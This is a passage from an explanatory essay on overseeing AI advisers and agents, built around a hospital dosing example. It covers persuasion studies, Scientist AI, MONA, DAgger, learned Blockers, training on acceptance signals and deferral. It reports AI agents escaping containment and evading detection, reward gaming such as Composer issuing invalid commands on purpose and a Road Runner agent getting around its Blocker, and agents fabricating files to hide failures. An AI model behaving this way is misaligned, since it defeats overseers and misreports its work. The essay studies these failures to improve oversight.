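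The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

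Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that its managers will notice when some of an adviser's many claims are false.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, a conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and one with AI by 21.3 pence.

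Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable at follow-up. This is reassuring about political opinion, but less so about an adviser whose user acts on the advice the same day, before its effect can fade.

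The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and most had less at stake than a doctor choosing a dose. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, which an honest adviser's developers would not do. The experiments measure how persuasive an AI can be if its training or its owner steers it towards a particular answer. Limiting the length and speed of its messages would make it somewhat less persuasive, although participants felt they learned less from the restricted AI.

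### What a lack of access prevents

Other harms do require the power to act. In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes that year's incidents in general terms, saying that agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. An AI that could only display text would have had to persuade a person to carry out each break-in, and most people would have refused.

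An advisory design thus offers two protections, human judgement and limited access. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 harmful recommendations at today's level of ability, then 1,000 more as a much more capable system. The numbers are invented, and the first column uses the 40% catch rate from earlier examples.

| | Today's AI | Much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
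| Rejected by the doctor | 400 | 50 |
| Rejected, but carried out by the AI anyway | 0 | 5 |
| Harmful recommendations carried out | 600 | 955 |

Human review becomes a weaker check as the AI improves, because reviewers get used to approving its recommendations, its plans become harder to follow, and its arguments become more convincing. A more capable AI may also make far fewer harmful recommendations, so total harm could still fall, but little of that reduction would be due to human review.

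Denying the AI access to the pumps still works almost as well in the second column, since the AI gets around the restriction in only 5 of 50 cases. But the restriction prevents little harm, because the doctor has access and usually does what the AI recommends. To be useful, the restriction must also apply to the person who takes the advice. If the pump refuses 80% of harmful doses no matter who orders them, 120 get through with today's AI and 191 with the better one, even though the doctor has almost stopped catching errors.

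Limits on access don't depend on anyone understanding the AI's reasoning, so they should hold up better than review as capability grows. They can still fail. An AI can't reach a pump that has no network connection until somebody connects it, but software barriers have flaws that a more capable system is more likely to find, as the 2026 escapes suggest. The owner also gains more by granting access as the AI becomes more useful.

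### A predictor with no goals

Some researchers want to build systems that remain trustworthy even when people can't check their advice. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that could account for the data. Another answers questions by weighing the theories:

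*P*(answer) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | theory)

Here *P* is a probability, and the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose one theory of how a drug works has a 70% probability and implies a 2% risk of bleeding, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and implies a 10% risk. The system reports 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. If the hospital accepts risks up to 3%, it should withhold the drug, even though the 2% risk under the more likely theory is within its limit.

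Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to help scientists and to study how to build more capable AI safely. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates the harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail would protect people even if they didn't understand the agent's plan.

The system is claimed to be safer because it has no stake in what people do with its answers. To stop a forecast from influencing the event it predicts, a user can ask what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist. The training objective also has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing power should make the system more honest. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with evidence that current systems can become more deceptive with more training.

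In July 2026, LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop the idea, announced a formal argument for it. Training would reward the system for how well its theories explain the data, and never for the consequences of its answers, which LawZero calls *consequence invariance*. This is meant to address the problem in the cost-cutting example, where the software gained by hiding the cancelled tests. The system would also learn to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. LawZero concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers. The result is mathematical, so it applies to a real system only to the extent that the system meets those conditions.

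The main objection is that a good predictor is most of what an agent needs. A user could ask which of a thousand actions would most probably bankrupt a competitor, then have a simple program carry out the top-ranked one. LawZero responds by putting actions in separate code that people can audit and adding a guardrail that withholds risky answers. These measures work for LawZero's own version, but someone with a copy could remove both. According to Infobae, Bengio accepts that the method needs strong governance because a safe technique can still fall into the wrong hands.

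Cost is another obstacle. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the long-term plan involves training the system from scratch. Bengio said at LawZero's launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). He hoped a demonstration would persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models.

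### A delegate that stays within its task

Supervised delegation is based on the assumption that people will want AI to act. The AI carries out tasks on request, but developers train it to have no lasting goals outside those tasks. It interprets instructions sensibly, as a good employee would, and does nothing beyond the task. If a doctor asked it to order tomorrow's blood tests, it would not also change a dose, even if the change would help the patient.

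Users supervise the AI by reporting when it misunderstood them, left something out or did more than they asked. Developers then use these reports to train the next version, penalising even helpful actions that went beyond the task. The claimed protection is that people can enforce the limits of a task. A doctor may be unable to judge the effects of a treatment plan over ten years, but can easily see that the AI changed a dose when asked only to order tests. Clear limits might also stop organisations from unintentionally giving the AI full autonomy through a series of small permissions.

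However, the AI learns from what its supervisors notice. In one well-known experiment, people rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a simulated robot hand, and it learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball so that the hand only appeared to grasp the ball. A more capable delegate could learn subtler ways of looking obedient. Proponents reply that other AI systems can help people supervise, for instance by arguing against the delegate's claims or examining its internal workings. They admit that these methods are unproven, and the persuasion results give some reason to worry about how well a human judge could choose between two very fluent AIs.

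### Rewarding only the steps an overseer approves

Training can also remove the incentive for hidden plans. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. Ordinary training credits each action with the rewards that follow it:

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the immediate reward, *r*₂ the next one, and *γ* a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A system can therefore learn a first step that makes sense only as preparation for cheating.

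*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces that sum with two terms for each step:

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

The first is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, made without waiting for the result. The system can still learn to take steps that bring benefits later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

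Suppose the dosing software scores 6 points for an honest recommendation. It could instead falsify the patient's recorded weight, losing 1 point, and then score 10 because a convenient dose now looks right. Ordinary training counts both steps together, so falsifying the weight earns 9 points, ignoring the small discount on later points, and the software learns to do it. Under MONA, the 10 points don't count towards the first step. An overseer who sees no reason to change the weight gives that step no approval, so it scores −1 and the software learns not to change the weight.

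*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains that neither part of the method is enough by itself. A short-sighted system can still cheat if cheating is rewarded immediately, and a far-sighted one can plan ways to win approval. The more approval depends on results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning, a weakness that its developers had identified themselves and that the paper takes up. If the hospital's overseers notice that software with altered weights gets better scores and start to approve the alterations, they restore the incentive that the method was meant to remove.

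MONA bases approval on the overseer's own forecast of where a step leads, so the software can't learn an excellent strategy whose steps look pointless to the overseer. Developers can adjust how much foresight comes from approval and how much from training on results, which lets them accept more risk on harmless tasks than on others.

MONA still relies on human judgement, but moves much of it from the ward to the training period, when an overseer has more time and no patient is waiting. The software can still win approval for a single bad step with a persuasive explanation. Given how Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaded people, developers would be wise to keep those explanations short and have overseers check the facts in them before approving a step.

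## Training autonomous systems on the records of advisory ones

MONA depends on an overseer who judges each step during training. An advisory system that recommends doses collects similar judgements in ordinary use, because a doctor accepts or changes each dose. Developers can use these judgements to train an autonomous system.

### What the records can teach

Developers can use different parts of each record, from the patient's situation to the doctor's correction and the outcome, to train different things.

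| What developers train | What it learns from | What it does in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| An imitator | The situation and the doctor's decision | Chooses the dose that a doctor would probably choose |
| A reward model | The advice and whether the doctor accepted it, or the outcome | Scores possible doses, so that training can favour those with high scores |
| A predictor of unsafe actions | The advice and whether the doctor blocked it as dangerous | Blocks doses that resemble those doctors have blocked |
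| A rule for asking for help | The situation and whether the doctor and the AI disagreed | Refers patients to a doctor where disagreement is common |

In the earlier example of 10,000 doses, doctors changed 390 and made 190 of those worse. A system trained to imitate the doctors' decisions would learn from those 190 mistakes as readily as from the 200 real corrections, because only the outcomes show which changes were mistakes.

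### Errors that compound

Imitation works much like other pattern recognition until one decision affects the next. Suppose software trained on doctors' dosing records adjusts a patient's blood-thinner infusion every hour for 100 hours, and errs in 1% of the situations the doctors encountered. Doctors rarely let a patient's blood become far too thin, so the records include few patients in that state. After one wrong dose, the software may face a patient unlike any in its training data and choose another wrong dose.

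On average, the software would get about 37 of the 100 decisions wrong if its first error made every later decision wrong too, and one wrong if it recovered immediately from each error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the worst case. Let *ε* be the imitator's error rate in the situations an expert encounters, and *T* the number of decisions in a row. The imitator's total cost, counted in mistakes, can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²*ε*. Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

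1. The expert performs the task, and developers record each situation and what the expert did.
2. They train a model to imitate the expert on these records.
3. The model performs the task, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the model reached.
4. Developers add these answers to all the earlier records and train a new model on everything.
5. They repeat the last two steps many times, then keep the model that does best in a test.

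The records now cover the situations the model's own errors lead to and how to recover from them. The bound on the extra loss falls to about *uTε*, where *u* is the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The table shows both bounds for *ε* = 0.01 and *u* = 1, ignoring constants.

| Decisions in a row (*T*) | Plain imitation (*T*²*ε*) | DAgger (*uTε*) |
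|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

A bound of 100 mistakes in 100 decisions is uninformative, because no method could make more. For a single decision, such as whether a photograph is genuine, the two methods have the same bound. The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its *ε* is the error rate in the situations its models reach, which may be harder than those the expert reaches.

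Ross and colleagues trained a simple program to steer in a racing game whose track floats in space. More laps by a human expert didn't improve the plain imitator, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because its expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger helped less with reading handwritten words letter by letter, where an earlier mistake changes only a small part of the program's next input. It raised accuracy there from 83.6% to 85.5%.

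The smaller bound depends on mistakes being reversible. If one wrong dose causes a fatal bleed, no expert can undo the harm, so *u* may be as large as *T*, in which case DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more favourable bound for plain imitation than the classic one. It analyses training with *log loss*, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the expert did. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the length of the task, provided that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly. Dosing software can't match doctors exactly if they act on things they see at the bedside that the software has no data on.

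An advisory design is poorly suited to DAgger because the doctor decides every dose and the records rarely show what happens after the software's mistakes. A supervised design collects better training data but exposes patients to those mistakes. A hospital could reduce the danger by having doctors say what they would do for simulated patients whom the software has already treated badly.

### Learning what to block

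Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a way to keep an agent from causing disasters while it learns. A person watched an agent learn three Atari games and blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect. The agent also lost points for each attempt. The researchers then trained a second model, the "Blocker", on the person's decisions so that it could take over the blocking.

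| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set the Blocker to stop anything even slightly suspicious, accepting some false alarms. They chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the games. Blocking an action at the last moment could also prevent some overdoses, but it wouldn't fix a badly planned course of treatment.

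In the game Road Runner, an agent found a way around a learned safeguard called the Blocker. By dying at the right moment, the agent could replay the easy first level and score more points than it could on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could move along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there to be killed, which the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, and the retrained version cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

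Human time was the larger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

human time = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

where *t* is the time to judge one observation, *ρ* the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and *N* the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to just over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, *ρ* rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that careful would have taken 110 days of human time to teach the same simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year.

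The same problem affects a hospital with a good adviser. If the AI gets 1% of doses wrong and doctors catch 40% of those errors, they correct only 40 of 10,000 doses, and few of those would have been fatal. One response is to generate dangerous examples deliberately. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) proposes generating the Blocker's training data with an agent that plans using a learned model of the game. This should reduce the amount of human labelling.

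### Robots that learn from interventions

Robots now learn from human corrections on tasks much closer to real work. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes robots from the company Physical Intelligence that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. As a robot attempts a task, a person sometimes takes over to correct it. People also record whether each attempt succeeded.

One model learns from the robot's attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. Its predictions are used to label each action as good or bad, depending on whether the robot made more progress than expected. The robot's main model trains on all the labelled actions, and when the robot is working, it produces the kind labelled good. This lets it learn from failures as well as from good examples. On the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure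 rate.

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and aren't enough by themselves, contrary to what DAgger's theory suggests. Human takeovers disrupt the task, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to make the robot faster. *PathTime-VLA* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Robots trained by imitation and DAgger corrections succeeded in 57 of 60 trials. Further training on outcomes raised this to 58, which could easily be chance, but made successful attempts faster.

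The Physical Intelligence robots are trained on the assumption that every human correction is good. That assumption is reasonable for an expert folding a shirt, but in the example of 10,000 doses it would lead to 190 harmful changes being labelled as good. *BEE* (2026) uses corrections more cautiously, by predicting how a person would correct each part of a robot's movement and how consistent those corrections would be. For example, people guiding a plug into a socket might agree on the height but not on the speed, so the robot would stay close to their height and be freer to find its own speed. The method succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two alternatives, and needed the fewest interventions on real robots.

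A hospital usually can't let software give a dose that a doctor thinks is dangerous, so its records don't show what would have happened if the patient had received it. Robot developers, by contrast, can let a robot drop a shirt to find out what happens next.

### Weaknesses that doctors hide

Suppose the software recommends 1,000 doses. Doctors follow 800 of the recommendations, in easy cases, and 1% of those patients come to harm. They override the other 200, in hard cases where the recommended dose would have harmed 15% of patients.

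| | Recommendations | Harm rate if carried out | Patients harmed if the AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases, followed | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Hard cases, overridden | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 3.8% | 38 |

In the log, 1% of the patients who received the software's dose came to harm. If the hospital let the software act alone, the rate would be 3.8%. The other 30 cases are missing from the log because doctors prevented them, which is the selective labels problem described earlier. Without assumptions about the overridden doses, the hospital can conclude only that the software acting alone would harm between 0.8% and 20.8% of patients.

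Doctors can also hide weaknesses in advice they follow. A doctor who accepts a dose but feels uneasy about it may order an extra blood test for the next morning and stop the drug before it does harm. The log then records that the doctor accepted the recommendation and the patient was unharmed.

Saunders and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in their Pong agent. With the Blocker in place, the agent mastered the game without a catastrophe, but it still attempted one about once in every 100 games. As it learned to avoid the catastrophic action, it stopped receiving the penalty, and its learned avoidance periodically faded. Its probability of choosing that action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The researchers could see this because they recorded what the agent attempted as well as what happened. The hospital should likewise keep every recommendation, including those nobody follows.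 Shadow mode, discussed in the next section, is based on the same idea.

Software trained to imitate doctors could in principle learn to handle hard cases from their decisions, but only if the records contain what the doctors knew. Suppose two patients have identical records, but the doctor gives one 8 mg and the other 4 mg because the second has recently fallen twice. Software trained to minimise its average squared error would recommend 6 mg for both, which is the wrong dose for each.

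### Ways to recover what is missing

Recording a reason for each override can fill some of the gap. If doctors keep writing "recent falls", developers know to add falls to the patient record. Saunders and colleagues suggested collecting explanations of why an action was catastrophic, so that a Blocker could learn from fewer examples. *OopsieRecover* (2026) tests a related idea on robots. A person who takes over from the robot also describes the intended behaviour in words, and a model uses the description to work out which part of the correction applies elsewhere. Average progress on real tasks reached 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, and the corrections carried over to new objects and scenes.

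This remedy depends on people knowing their reasons and stating them honestly. A busy doctor may pick the first reason on a menu. The reason must also concern something the software could observe, and "the patient looked unwell" may not meet that condition.

Without endangering anyone, simulation can show what the software's dose would have done, if the simulated patients respond as real ones would. Developers can check this against the records for ordinary doses, but the records contain few patients who received the software's dose in a hard case. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues found that people were harder to simulate than machines when they trained a programming agent. They could reproduce the computer that runs the agent's commands fairly accurately, but had more difficulty modelling the user.

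A randomised trial gives the most direct evidence. Where doctors consider both the software's dose and their own acceptable, the hospital can choose between them at random and compare the results. To apply the result to all 200 hard cases, the hospital would have to assume that the cases outside the trial resemble those in it, which is doubtful because doctors excluded them for fear of harm.

Sometimes a hospital can randomise the advice but not what doctors do with it, a problem statisticians call *incomplete compliance*. For example, an order form might randomly start with either the software's dose or a standard one, and doctors could change it.

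| | Software's dose pre-filled | Standard dose pre-filled |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Received the software's dose | 700 | 200 |
| Came to harm | 25 | 20 |

Comparing all the patients who received the software's dose with all those who didn't would be misleading, because doctors chose it for the easier cases. Comparing the two columns avoids this problem. Pre-filling the software's dose led 500 more patients to receive it and five more to be harmed, so the estimated effect of the dose is 5/500, or one percentage point more harm. In general,

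effect = difference in harm rates / difference in the share receiving the software's dose

This calculation assumes that the pre-filled number affects patients only through their dose, and that no doctor does the opposite of whatever the form suggests. A real trial would also need many more patients, since a difference between 25 and 20 could easily be due to chance.

Even with perfect data, the estimate covers only the 500 patients per thousand whose dose depended on the form. Doctors refused the software's dose for another 300 even when it was pre-filled. The trial doesn't measure what that dose would have done to them, and they are likely to include the hardest cases. Extending the estimate to them means assuming the software's dose would affect them the same way, and the doctors' refusals are a reason to doubt that.

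### Systems that learn to be accepted

Outcomes are often slow or unclear, so developers are tempted to train on acceptance instead. Coding assistants provide most of the evidence. Cursor, a programming editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the user's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on users' responses. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If the user will accept with probability *p*, a suggestion earns on average

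0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. According to the company, the trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users accepted 25 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 25 of the new model's 79. The benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

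Acceptance is a reasonable training goal when the user can see at once whether a suggestion fits, but a poor one when people accept or reject for other reasons. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past were more likely to accept new ones. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) found that when suggestions appeared without delay, 8.7% of rejections came within 0.3 seconds, probably before the developer had read anything. In the set-up described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user was interrupted.

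A system trained on such signals can also learn to gain acceptance without being more useful. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing on the acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to count how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. In early training, its model then produced overly long completions full of comments, until developers penalised unnecessary comments.

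Cursor's programming agent, Composer, learned two subtler ways to avoid bad scores while training on interactions with live users. Jackson and colleagues had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Counting invalid commands as failures fixed the problem. Composer also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses in which it edited code fell sharply until the developers changed the reward.

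In the hospital, software with a similar reward could refer every difficult patient to a doctor. That would be safe, but it would provide little evidence of whether the software could handle those patients alone.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch than simulations do, because people trying to get work done notice when the agent doesn't help, so each trick serves as a bug report. Their results partly support this. In a comparison on live users, the trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But the argument depends on users noticing. A programmer sees a broken command within seconds, while the effects of a slightly excessive dose may appear days later and look like part of the illness.

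Records of advice also have limited value for training if they contain only successes. GitHub found that training on good edits couldn't explicitly teach a model what makes an edit bad. It added a grader that scores the model's suggestions and trained the model further on those scores. Developers can check a grader like this against tests of whether the code works. A hospital would need a grader that does more than predict what doctors will approve.

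### Tired approvals as training data

Careless reviewers affect future versions of a system as well as current patients. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a fluent explanation without checking it, and developers treat the approval as a success. The next version learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever reviewers approve outputs they haven't carefully checked.

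In the earlier example of declining review, doctors corrected 200 of the software's 500 errors in January but only 80 in June. Training a system on June's records would therefore reward 84% of the software's errors, compared with 60% for January's records, and the system would have less than half as many real corrections to learn from.

A more capable system might learn which errors its overseers miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. If an agent can predict what its overseer won't inspect, it can choose explanations or timing that hide a problem.

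The paper argues that the loop could occur but doesn't measure it. Each part of the loop is well supported, since reviewers approve more dangerous commands late in a session and Composer exploited flaws in its reward. It is unknown how strongly the parts reinforce each other in practice, and developers would weaken the loop by also training on outcomes or test results.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of review quality before training on them. The hospital could do this with its planted errors, leaving out approvals from weeks when doctors caught few of them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which would be a sign that the agent is adapting to weak review.

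### Assistance games

Assistance games are meant to remove the incentive to win approval. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI act in the same environment and share the same goal, but only the person knows what the goal is. The AI has to infer it from what the person does while helping to achieve it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the aim as maximising the expected value of

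*R*(*s*₁, *a*ᴴ₁, *a*ᴿ₁; *θ*) + *γR*(*s*₂, *a*ᴴ₂, *a*ᴿ₂; *θ*) + …

Here *s* is the current situation, *a*ᴴ the human's action and *a*ᴿ the AI's. The reward *R* depends on *θ*, which represents the human's goal and is hidden from the AI. As before, *γ* gives later rewards less weight.

The reward in the formula depends on what the doctor really wants for the patient, not on approval, so the AI gains nothing if a doctor approves a bad dose. An AI that is unsure of the goal also has a reason to ask. Suppose acting on a correct guess earns 10 points, acting on a wrong one loses 30, and asking first loses 1. An AI that is 80% sure expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points from acting and 10 − 1 = 9 from asking, so it should ask. At 99%, it expects 9.6 points from acting, so it should act. Unlike Composer, which asked questions to avoid blame, this AI asks only when the answer is worth the interruption.

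Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. The assistant had to work out a person's plan for a house by watching the person. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas most earlier experiments had used about ten possible goals or fewer. The assistant used one network to predict the person's actions and the likely rewards, and a search procedure to plan with those predictions. The table shows results with a simulated person.

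| | Share of the house completed | Actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 |
| With an assistant trained by a standard method | 71.6% | 203 |
| With the new assistant | 79.8% | 158 |

The standard method learned early in training that most of its blocks were wrong and ended up building almost nothing. The new assistant did about a quarter of the building work. It also learned from corrections in a way that a simple imitator might not. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

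With real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions needed. Players rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. These results are better evidence than the simulation results, because the assistant had been trained with a simulated person and could have failed with real ones.

The claim about deception follows from the definition of the game, and the experiment did not test it. During training, the computer had the true design of each house and could score every block against it. A hospital has no such record of what its doctors want. If developers estimate this from approvals, they restore the incentive to win approval that the game was meant to remove.

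The method also needs an accurate model of how people behave, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the software estimates a 10% chance that a dose is wrong, and a doctor approves it. If the software assumes that doctors catch 95% of errors, it will lower its estimate to about 0.6%. But if doctors catch only 16%, as they did in June, the chance is still about 8.6%. A tired doctor's approval is therefore weak evidence that a dose is right, and software that assumes otherwise will be overconfident.

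Developers usually build models of human behavior from records of what people did, and the best ones in Minecraft relied partly on imitation. The Minecraft players were attentive, could see every block and knew exactly what they were building. A harder test would pair the assistant with people who approve its work without looking, and measure whether it detects that they aren't checking.

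## Deciding which decisions the AI may take alone

An AI that is unsure what a doctor wants should ask when the answer is worth the interruption. A hospital can apply the same reasoning to each dose, letting its software order some doses alone and pass the rest to a doctor. Researchers call a rule that divides cases in this way *deferral*.

### Comparing two expected losses

Suppose a wrong dose causes a loss *L*. In a particular case, the software has a probability *e*ᴬ of being wrong. A doctor who decides the case instead has a probability *e*ᴴ of being wrong, and the doctor's time costs *r*. The software should act alone when its expected loss is the smaller one:

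*e*ᴬ*L* < *e*ᴴ*L* + *r*

Suppose a wrong dose counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a doctor's review counts as a loss of 5, and doctors are wrong in 2% of cases. Referring a case to a doctor then has an average loss of 0.02 × 1,000 + 5 = 25. If the software has a 1% chance of being wrong, acting alone has an average loss of 10, so it should act. If it has a 4% chance, the average loss is 40, so it should refer the case. The two options are equal when the software's chance of error is 2.5%.

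That line depends on how much a wrong dose costs. If a wrong dose cost only 100, the software could act alone with up to a 7% chance of error, because the doctor's time would cost more than the mistakes it prevented. If a wrong dose cost 100,000, the line would fall to 2.005%. The cost of review would then hardly matter, so the case should go to the doctor only if the doctor makes fewer serious errors than the software.

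Dividing cases between the software and doctors can be better than giving them all to either one. Suppose the software errs on 1% of 9,000 easy doses and 4% of 1,000 hard ones, while doctors err on 2% of both.

| Who decides | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Doctors decide every dose | 250,000 |
| Software decides every dose | 130,000 |
| Software decides the easy doses, doctors the hard ones | 115,000 |

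The doctors' 2% error rate has to apply to the cases referred to them. If doctors get 5% of the hard cases wrong, referring one costs 55, and the software should decide that case itself despite its own 4% error rate.

The figure also depends on what the doctor sees. Suppose the doctor reviews the software's dose instead of choosing one independently, with the 40% catch rate and 2% false override rate used earlier. The final dose in these hard cases is then wrong about 4.3% of the time, and referral costs 48, more than letting the software act. The hospital would do better to send such cases to the doctor without the recommended dose.

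### Training a system to defer

The older method, rejection learning, lets a model decline to answer when it isn't confident and penalizes every refusal equally. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) points out that this ignores how well the next decision-maker would do. In its example, a model is poor at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it, so the model should answer anyway. The paper proves that rejection learning is the special case in which the next decision-maker does equally well on every example.

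In *learning to defer*, a system learns which cases to pass to another decision-maker. Researchers tested this with simulated decision-makers. In one test on records of criminal defendants, the decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions about younger people, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to pass on more cases about older people, on whom the decision-maker was reliable, and the best versions beat both the model and the decision-maker alone.

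Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a simple way to train such a system. They add "defer" to the list of answers a model can give, and train it to minimise

−log *P*(correct answer) − *m* × log *P*(defer)

Here *m* is 1 if the expert got that training case right and 0 if not. The probabilities of all the answers, including "defer", add up to 1. Favouring the correct answer reduces the model's loss, and deferring also reduces it, but only when the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training produces the rule that minimises errors, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

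The same framework can include the cost of review. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as a fixed amount for asking the expert, plus another amount if the expert is wrong. In the hospital example, these would be 5 and 1,000.

An alternative is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the expert will be right, then leave the decision to the expert when the second model is more confident than the first. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two methods on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They used labels that about fifty people had given each picture to simulate an average person, who was right 95.2% of the time.

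| Method | Share of pictures the AI decided | AI's accuracy on those | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing separate confidence estimates | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Learning to answer and defer together | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

Comparing confidence did no better than leaving every picture to the person. The jointly trained system decided fewer pictures itself but was nearly always right about them. It needed human labels for only 5,000 pictures, because the researchers used those labels to predict people's mistakes on the other 50,000.

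Dividing cases between a model and a human expert can also make decisions less fair than leaving them all to either one. In a test on offensive tweets, a model was 22.6 percentage points more likely to flag harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. For the simulated expert, the gap was 3 points. When the researchers divided the tweets between the two by comparing their confidence, the gap rose to 44.9 points. A hospital should therefore check the combined system's errors for each group of patients.

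### Errors the AI doesn't recognise

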